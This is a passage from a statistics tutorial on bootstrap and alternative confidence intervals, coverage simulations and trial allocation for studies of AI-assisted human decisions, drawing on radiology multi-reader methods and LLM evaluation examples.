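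The smoothed bootstrap does not solve this problem, because it adds only a little random noise to each resampled value, and noise of a few cents can't produce a $20 loss. It is useful for continuous payoffs, such as those for probability predictions. With 20 units, the bootstrap standard error is 2.5% too small, and adding noise with a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the units, corrects this. For right-or-wrong payoffs, noise would create impossible values, but drawing n − 1 units instead of n makes the same correction.

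Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence interval for an average can guarantee its coverage for every possible distribution. A large enough loss can change the true average substantially and still be too rare to appear in the data. Payoffs with a known range avoid this result. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at least 95% coverage for n independent values between M₁ and M₂ if the interval extends

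(M₂ − M₁) × √(ln 40/(2n))

on either side. For the 200 participants' averages, which must lie between 0 and 50 cents, this is 4.8 cents, compared with 1.2 for the t interval. With the $20 penalty, the range grows to $20.50, and even 2,000 unrelated trials give a margin of 62 cents. Empirical Bernstein intervals also use the observed variance and can be narrower, but Owen notes that both kinds are much wider than the usual approximations. For rare losses, a separate limit on their frequency is more informative.

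### Perfect scores

If an AI gets all 20 profiles right, every resample of those profiles also has a perfect score. The percentile interval for its payoff then has zero width at 50 cents, as if the AI could never make a mistake. The textbook formula has the same flaw, because √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero when p is 1. An interval for the team's lead also has zero width if participants copy the AI on every trial.

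Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true accuracy in small tests of language models. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook interval. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The percentile bootstrap also covered the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every dataset size.

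The Wilson interval includes every possible accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but calculates the standard error from p itself. For 20 right answers out of 20, the lower limit solves

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

which gives p = 83.9%, so the AI's payoff is between 41.9 and 50 cents. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one right and one wrong answer to the data, and gives 83.9% to 99.9%. The exact binomial interval is slightly wider, at 83.2% to 100%.

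The result for the Wilson interval is stronger evidence than the results for the Bayesian intervals, because the Bayesian intervals assumed the same uniform distribution of accuracies that the simulation used. An interval whose prior matches the simulation has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the textbook ones. The same caution applies to their simulation of grouped questions, in which only a Bayesian model with the same grouping, and not the usual cluster adjustment, achieved the right coverage.

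The Wilson formula assumes independent answers, so an analyst shouldn't apply it to 4,000 grouped trials. If all 4,000 answers were right, the data would give no estimate of the intraclass correlation. For a claim about new profiles, the safe choice is to count the 20 profiles as 20 successes. The lower limit of 83.9% then applies to the share of profiles that the whole group would get right, and average accuracy is at least as high as that share.

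### Lopsided scoring rules

A scoring rule that penalizes one mistake much more than others gives payoffs a long tail of losses. Under one guideline from Boos and Hughes-Oliver, a 95% t interval needs at least (5.66γ)² independent units to cover the true average 94% of the time. The table applies this guideline to a scoring rule with only two payoffs, the lower being the loss.

| Share of trials with the loss | Skewness | Independent trials needed |
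|---|---|---|
| 28% (wrong answers in the running example) | −1.0 | 31 |
| 5% | −4.1 | 550 |
| 1% | −9.8 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | −32 | 32,000 |

Some online shopping data are so skewed that the same guideline calls for 114,000 observations, according to Owen.

A good interval extends further towards the tail, so when the tail consists of large losses, the lower limit should be further from the average than the upper limit. If a study observes few losses, its average is too high and its standard error is too small, so the lower limit has to be many of those small standard errors away to include the truth. If the study observes unusually many losses, its standard error is already inflated, so the upper limit can be fewer standard errors away.

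Hesterberg illustrates the effect of skewness with 1,664 right-skewed repair times. The t interval extends 0.70 on either side of the average. The percentile interval extends 0.68 below the average and 0.72 above it, and the bootstrap-t interval extends 0.65 below and 0.76 above. The percentile interval makes only about a third of the necessary correction for skewness.

An analyst can make nearly the whole correction without resampling. With c equal to the skewness divided by 6√n, and t the usual table value, Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted interval is

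x̄ + (s/√n) × [c(1 + 2t²) ± t]

where x̄ is the average. It closely matched bootstrap-t on the repair times and needed 220 exponential units to meet his standard of accuracy. For the team's lead over the AI it gives −4.4 to 8.1 cents. It can't help if the sample contains too few losses to reveal the skewness.

### How many resamples to draw

Two analysts who bootstrap the same data with different random seeds get slightly different intervals. With r resamples, the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the reported 2.5th percentile has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975/r). With 1,000 resamples, the reported value could easily fall anywhere between the 1.5th and 3.5th percentiles of the full distribution. Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 resamples are needed to keep it between the 2.25th and 2.75th with 95% probability. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more for borderline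 results.

For B in the running example, the random error in each end of the percentile interval has a standard deviation of about 0.16 cents with 100 resamples, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.016 with 10,000. The error with 10,000 is small enough for most purposes, but not for the one-sided test in section 5, where the lower limit for the team's lead over the AI was only about 0.01 cents. The random error in that limit is about the same size, so whether the study reports complementarity could depend on the random seed.

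For BCa, DiCiccio and Efron suggest about 2,000 resamples, ten times what a standard error requires, but BCa can choose percentiles far into the tail. For the two penalties above, its upper end is the 99.8th percentile, and only about five of 2,000 resamples lie beyond that. For bootstrap-t, Hall (1986) showed in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval* that using few resamples doesn't harm coverage if the intended level is a multiple of 1/(r + 1), though it can make the intervals longer. This is why analysts often draw 999 or 9,999 resamples. Correct average coverage still isn't a good reason to use few resamples. Hesterberg compares relying on it to flipping a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval.

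### When an interval and a test disagree

Analysts often call a difference significant if its bootstrap interval excludes zero. A permutation test is a more direct way to test for a difference. To compare the two explanation styles, the analyst shuffles the style labels among the 200 participants, keeping each person's 20 trials together, and recomputes the difference many times. If x of r shuffles give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the one-sided p-value is (x + 1)/(r + 1). Doubling the smaller of the p-values for the two directions gives the two-sided p-value, which would be about 0.10 for the 2-cent difference in section 6.

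The test relies on the random assignment of participants, so it works in small and skewed samples, where intervals are less reliable. But it tests only whether the style made any difference on these profiles. It doesn't give an interval for the size of the effect, and it can be misleading if the styles produce equal averages but different amounts of variation.

The choice of test can have practical consequences. Hesterberg consulted on a case in which the telephone company Verizon faced a penalty if its repairs were significantly slower for competitors' customers. Regulators compared 23 of those repairs with 1,664 of Verizon's own, using a 1% threshold. Their t-test gave a p-value of 0.0044, below the threshold, but a permutation test gave 0.0171, above it. Hesterberg considers the permutation test clearly right, because the data were skewed and the groups very unequal in size.

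Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, report a narrower disagreement between a bootstrap interval and a significance test. Two language models, working as AI agents, each attempted 40 software repair tasks three times under each of two workflows. The agent either started work immediately or first had to plan without seeing a description of the fault. With the larger of two computing budgets, 143 of 240 attempts succeeded without planning and 123 of 240 with it, a difference of −8.3 percentage points. Resampling the tasks gave a percentile interval of −15.8 to −0.8, which excludes zero. A sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference, gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

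The two results are less contradictory than they look. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.8 points. The sign-flip test measures the spread of the tasks' differences around zero instead of around their average, which raises the standard error to about 4.1 points and gives a p-value of roughly 0.04. The test also counts random patterns that tie with the real result. Ties are common because each task's difference is a multiple of one sixth, and counting them adds another percentage point or more to the p-value. Random error from using 2,000 resamples is about 0.2 points, too little to explain the disagreement.

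Zhang and colleagues reasonably describe the result as sensitive to the inference procedure. Both methods give moderate evidence against planning, but only one reaches conventional significance. With the smaller budget, the methods agreed that planning lowered the success rate. The estimated drop was 23.3 points (15.4 to 30.4), with a sign-flip p-value of 0.00001. Researchers should choose the main method before seeing the data and report both results if another reasonable method changes the conclusion.

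## Testing the interval and choosing an alternative

The coverage figures in the previous section describe simple averages of unrelated units. No published table covers 200 people who judge the same 20 profiles with an AI about as accurate as they are. But an analyst can measure the coverage of her own procedure by simulating studies in which she knows the true payoffs. She would:

1. estimate from the study or a pilot how much participants differ, how much items differ, and how accurate the people and the AI are;
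2. generate an artificial study with those values, drawing new participants and, if the claim is about new items, new items;
3. run the whole planned analysis on it, including any clustering or choice of adviser;
4. record whether each interval contains the true value and, if not, whether it lies above or below it;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times.

With 2,000 simulated studies, the estimated coverage has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a sound 95% interval should have estimated coverage between 94% and 96%. The analyst should also compare the average bootstrap standard error with the actual standard deviation of the 2,000 estimates. If the standard errors are too small, she is probably resampling the wrong unit. If they are right but the estimates are off on average, the estimates are biased, and widening the interval will not correct that.

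### A simulation with nearly tied advisers

The following simulation keeps the design of the running example but raises the accuracy of people alone from 60% to 69%, close to the AI's 70%. Each of 200 participants gets a skill a, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. Each of 20 profiles gets an easiness b, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, and the AI is right on each profile with probability 0.7. A participant's answer is then right with probability

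Φ(c + a + b)

where Φ is the normal distribution function from section 7, and c depends on the situation:

| Situation | Average accuracy | c |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 69% | 0.61 |
| With the AI, which is right | 85% | 1.28 |
| With the AI, which is wrong | 41.7% | −0.26 |

In this model, the average accuracy over all people and profiles is exactly Φ(c/√(1 + 0.6² + 0.4²)), so the analyst knows the true value without simulating it. The true payoffs are 34.5 cents for people alone, 35 for the AI and 36 for the team. R∅ is 35 cents, and R is the same because a new profile gives no information about who is right. Participants account for about 10% of the variance of a single trial, as before, and the team's accuracy varies by about 10 percentage points between profiles on which the AI gives equally good advice.

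To test a claim about fixed profiles, the analyst draws the 20 profiles once and reuses them in every simulated study. The true values are then averages over those 20 profiles.

The next table shows the pattern that would identify each mistake. The percentages come from the variance formulas in earlier sections, not from simulations.

| Mistake | Expected coverage | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
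| Resampling single trials to get an interval for B | 78% with the same profiles, 22% with new ones | Coverage returns to 95% if each person judges one profile that nobody else sees |
| Resampling only participants for a claim about new profiles | 34% | Coverage is right with fixed profiles, and falls to 11% with 2,000 participants |
| Resampling participants and then their trials | 98% with the same profiles | Intervals are too wide |
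| Fitting and scoring R on the same rows | Close to 0% | Every interval lies above the truth, however many people take part |
| Using percentile intervals for the lead over the better adviser | Depends on how close the advisers are | Misses fall mostly on one side, and even out when one adviser is clearly better |
| Using 1.96 standard errors with 20 profiles | About 93% | Misses fall on both sides, and become rarer with more profiles |

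The second row is the easiest to misread. Adding participants narrows the interval but does not reduce the error from the choice of profiles, so coverage gets worse.

The simulation's results depend on the values put into it. With 20 profiles, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between them runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, so the analyst should run the simulation at both ends of that range. She should also try a skewed distribution of difficulty, because a regression that assumes normal effects will look good in a simulation that draws them from a normal distribution.

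### Published simulations

Radiology researchers have tested their methods this way since 1997. In their studies, several readers, usually radiologists, judge the same cases with each of two imaging tests. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) reports simulations of studies in which both tests had the same average AUC. The standard Obuchowski–Rockette method, described below, wrongly found a difference in 6.1% to 6.4% of studies with three readers and in 4.5% to 5.2% of those with five or ten, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

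Hillis then made the two tests identical in every respect, not just equal on average. A variant of the method that lacks one safeguard produced a negative variance in up to 10.4% of studies with three readers, compared with at most 0.9% in the first simulation. A researcher who tested only equal averages could easily have missed the problem. An analyst comparing two similar styles of explanation should therefore include a run in which the styles are identical.

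*Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* shows why step 3 calls for the whole analysis. It tests a program that resamples readers' ratings of images. With one reader and few cases, the program's intervals were too short when it computed the AUC directly from the ratings and too long when it fitted a smooth curve first, even though the resampling was the same in both.

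When a study finds no effect, simulation can also show how large an effect it could have missed. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that particular people gained more from AI on harder or easier questions. They ran simulated data through their full analysis and showed that they would have had an 80% chance of detecting such differences if the variance of these differences had been at least 16% of the variance in people's overall gains.

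### Regression with participant and item effects

If a coverage test shows that the bootstrap does badly, the main alternative is a regression that directly estimates the variation between participants and between items. For right-or-wrong answers, a crossed regression has the same form as the simulation above, with one effect for each participant and one for each item. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, argue that conventional power analysis fails for such experiments because its models don't treat the stimuli (the items here) as a source of random variation.

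With few units, a regression gains precision from its assumptions. Unlike a bootstrap, a regression that assumes normally distributed skill allows for people who are better or worse than anyone in the sample. It also handles unequal numbers of trials well. If the normality assumption is wrong, for instance because two of 20 profiles are far harder than the rest, the interval can be wrong too.

Regression coefficients also need to be converted into payoffs, and a common mistake is to predict the payoff for an average participant and profile instead of averaging over all participants and profiles. In the simulation, a participant of average skill judging a profile of average difficulty is right with probability Φ(1.28), or 90%, when the AI is right, but the average accuracy of all participants on all such profiles is 85%. Using the first kind of figure for the team would put B at 37.4 cents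 instead of 36, an error larger than the team's lead over the AI. Predicting the payoff for many simulated people and profiles and then averaging the predictions avoids this error.

The preregistered regression in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues includes participant effects but no house effects. Leaving out house effects should have little effect on the standard errors, because each person saw 12 houses drawn from 733. In a condition with 70 people, each judgment shares its house with only about one other on average. If houses accounted for 15% of the variance, the standard error for that condition's average would be about 8% too small. The error would be smaller for the change between two rounds with the same houses. Leaving out profile effects matters far more in the running example, where 200 people judge each profile.

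The formula has a more serious limitation. It models both the average error and the spread of errors as

AI × explanation + round + participant

The model has a term for the round (with or without AI advice) but no interaction between round and condition, so it assumes that AI advice shrinks the spread by the same proportion in every condition. If advice halves everyone's error, a group that starts at 14% improves by 7 points and a group that starts at 12% improves by 6, even if their explanations were equally useful. If Guo and colleagues ran the formula as printed, the estimated differences in improvement reflect differences in the groups' overall errors. Adding the interaction would fix this.

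### Methods from radiology

Radiologists needed their own methods because, as Hillis explains, a reader's AUC is calculated from a whole set of cases. A single case has no AUC, so an ordinary regression with reader and case effects has no outcome to model. Average payoffs don't have this problem, since every trial has a payoff. But Rᵐ, the best payoff at a participant's own rate of following the AI, has the same problem as AUC because it is calculated from all of that participant's trials together.

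The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method gets round the difficulty by leaving out one case at a time. If θ is a reader's AUC on n cases and θ₋ᵢ is the AUC without case i, the method assigns that case the pseudovalue

nθ − (n − 1)θ₋ᵢ

and then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues. For an average payoff, the pseudovalue is exactly the payoff of the trial, so the method becomes the mean-squares calculation from section 4.

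The Obuchowski–Rockette method keeps one accuracy figure per reader and condition, and allows their errors to be correlated because the readers share cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe it as the more general of the two methods, with Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz as a special case. For k readers and two conditions, the variance of the difference is

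(2/k) × [MS + max{k(C₂ − C₃), 0}]

MS is the mean square for the interaction between reader and condition. C₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and C₃ is the covariance between two readers' errors in different conditions. The term 2MS/k equals the variance of the readers' individual gains divided by k, which is essentially what the participant bootstrap estimates. The rest, 2(C₂ − C₃), comes from the choice of cases. The maximum prevents a negative variance.

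Gallas's method estimates the variance without assuming a distribution for the ratings. Hillis showed that when two AUCs are compared and both methods use unbiased covariance estimates, Gallas's test statistic equals the Obuchowski–Rockette statistic without the safeguard.

With few readers, the main advantage of these methods over a percentile bootstrap is that they use a t or F distribution with suitable degrees of freedom. Obuchowski–Rockette's are

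(k − 1) × [total variance / variance from readers alone]²

This formula suits radiology, where a handful of readers judge many cases. It works badly when there are many participants and few items, as in many human-AI studies. For the 6-cent gain from AI advice in section 6, it gives thousands of degrees of freedom, and so a multiplier of 1.96. The multiplier should be about 2.09, because the uncertainty comes mostly from only 20 profiles. One alternative is to use Gallas's degrees of freedom, which take into account the number of cases as well as readers. For average payoffs, the analyst can also swap the roles and treat the profiles as the "readers".

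| Method | Main assumption | With few units |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way bootstrap | The sample resembles the population | Intervals usually too narrow |
| Crossed regression | Participant and item effects follow a stated distribution | Works if the distribution is right |
| Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz | Reader effects are normal; cases are plentiful | Good with five readers, less so with few cases |
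| Gallas | Readers and cases are random samples | Can give a negative variance |

For an average or a difference between averages, all of these methods should agree closely when the design is balanced and there are many participants and items. *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) compared three analyses of a study of computer-aided breast cancer detection. All three estimated a gain in AUC of 0.0076, with standard errors of 0.0040, 0.0042 and 0.0043. If the standard errors from two methods differ by much more than these do, the analyst should first check whether both methods treat the same things as random. Methods that agree will still give intervals that are too narrow if they all ignore the variation between items.

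### A recent AI-assisted reading study

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, had six radiologists read 258 ultrasound examinations, half of them malignant. The radiologists read every case without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with a commercial AI. Their average AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953. The Obuchowski–Rockette method, treating both readers and cases as random, gave an interval of 0.013 to 0.050 for the gain.

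We can estimate from the published figures how much of this interval's uncertainty comes from the choice of cases. The six radiologists gained between 0.008 and 0.051 each, which gives a standard error of 0.006 for the average gain if the cases are treated as fixed. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.009, so the choice of cases contributed roughly half of the variance, even though there were 258.

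The result for accuracy is less clear. Accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 79.1% (75.1 to 82.6) to 83.9% (80.2 to 87.0), and the interval for the increase is −2.4 to 11.9. Those limits equal 80.2 − 82.6 and 87.0 − 75.1, so somebody appears to have subtracted the opposite ends of the two separate intervals. This amounts to the overlap test that section 6 warned against. The reported p-value of 0.061 implies an interval of about −0.2 to 9.8, which still includes zero, but barely.

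Kwon and colleagues also report that the AI alone misclassified 33 cases, so its accuracy was 87.2%, higher than that of the assisted radiologists. The team therefore did not achieve complementarity by simple accuracy. But the AI missed at least 12 of the 129 cancers, or 9%, while the assisted radiologists missed 4% on average, so a scoring rule that penalised missed cancers heavily enough would give the team a higher score than the AI.

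### Dividing a fixed number of trials

Researchers can do more for an interval when they design the study than when they analyse it. If everyone has to judge the same items, the variance formula from section 4 is smallest when

items / participants = ρi/ρp

where ρi and ρp are the shares of variance from items and participants. With 4,000 trials and the earlier shares of 0.15 and 0.1, the best choice is about 77 profiles and 52 participants. The standard error of B would be 1.43 cents, compared with 2.03 for 200 participants and 20 profiles.

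Giving people different profiles from a large bank is better still, because it removes the need to trade the number of participants against the number of profiles. Section 4's bank of 200 profiles reduced the standard error to 0.85 cents. With the same 4,000 trials, 400 participants judging 10 profiles each from a bank of 400 would reduce it to 0.64 cents.

The difference is just as large for the chance of detecting an effect. Suppose the team's true lead over the AI averaged 5 cents and varied between profiles as much as in section 6. With 200 participants who all judged the same 20 profiles, the study would have about a 39% chance of finding a significant lead on new profiles. An unlimited number of participants would raise this only to 41%. If each of the 200 instead judged 20 profiles from a bank of 80, the chance would be about 89%.

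Radiologists use a similar arrangement called a split-plot design, in which each group of readers gets its own group of cases. Obuchowski and colleagues found that, with 720 readings in total, a design with six readers in two groups and 60 patients per group was 20% more efficient than one in which six readers all judged the same 60 patients. A design with nine readers in three groups and 720 readings was slightly more efficient than one with 1,440 readings, in which six readers all judged the same 120 patients. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proved that such designs increase precision without adding readers or readings. However, they require more cases with a known true answer, which is expensive when establishing the answer takes a biopsy but inexpensive when the cases are exam questions.

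How many trials each person should do depends on what it costs to recruit them. If recruiting and training one participant costs as much as r trials, and the bank is large enough that items rarely repeat, the best number of trials per person is

√(r × (1 − ρp)/ρp)

With ρp = 0.1 and a recruitment cost equal to 10 trials, this is about 9 or 10. For doctors, whose recruitment might cost as much as 200 trials, it is about 42.

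Hillis and Schartz illustrate how the required size of a study depends on its intended claim. Using pilot data from five radiologists who compared two kinds of MRI, they calculated how many cases five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The readers would need 213 cases for a claim about new readers and new cases, 166 for new readers and the same cases, and 126 for the same readers and new cases. With three readers, even 2,000 cases were not enough for the claim about new readers and new cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general.

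Having the same people work in both conditions also saves trials. In the same example, eight readers who used both kinds of MRI needed 2,144 readings, while two separate groups of ten needed 2,700. But experiments on AI explanation styles often need separate groups, because people can't forget an explanation they have already seen.

Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, argue that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original. A replication that reused the 20 profiles would reproduce whatever was peculiar about them.

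### What a paper should report

Missing details limit later research as well as the original paper. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of lung-nodule detection, pooled studies in which the same readers judged the same scans with and without AI. None of the studies reported the paired data or the within-reader correlations, so the meta-analysis had to treat related results as independent, which, according to the paper, probably made its intervals too narrow.

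A good description of a bootstrap can be short. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* (2026) states that the patient was the resampling unit, that all nine findings and all readers' judgments for a patient stayed together, and that the intervals were percentile intervals from 5,000 resamples. These details are enough to tell that the intervals reflect how the results could vary with new patients but the same readers.

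For a study of AI-assisted decisions, a paper should report:

- the scoring rule, and the exact definition of every benchmark, including whether the researchers scored R on items they had not used to fit it;
- the numbers of participants, items and trials, the range of trials per participant and per item, and how the researchers chose the items;
- the resampling unit, what stayed together in each draw, and whether the claim covers new people, new items or both;
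- the type of interval, the number of resamples, and how many the analysis dropped;
- an interval for each difference the paper draws conclusions from, and not only for each condition;
- the estimated variation between participants and between items, and the correlation between conditions;
- the settings and results of any coverage test;
- the trial-level data, with anonymous participant and item numbers, so that others can resample a different unit.
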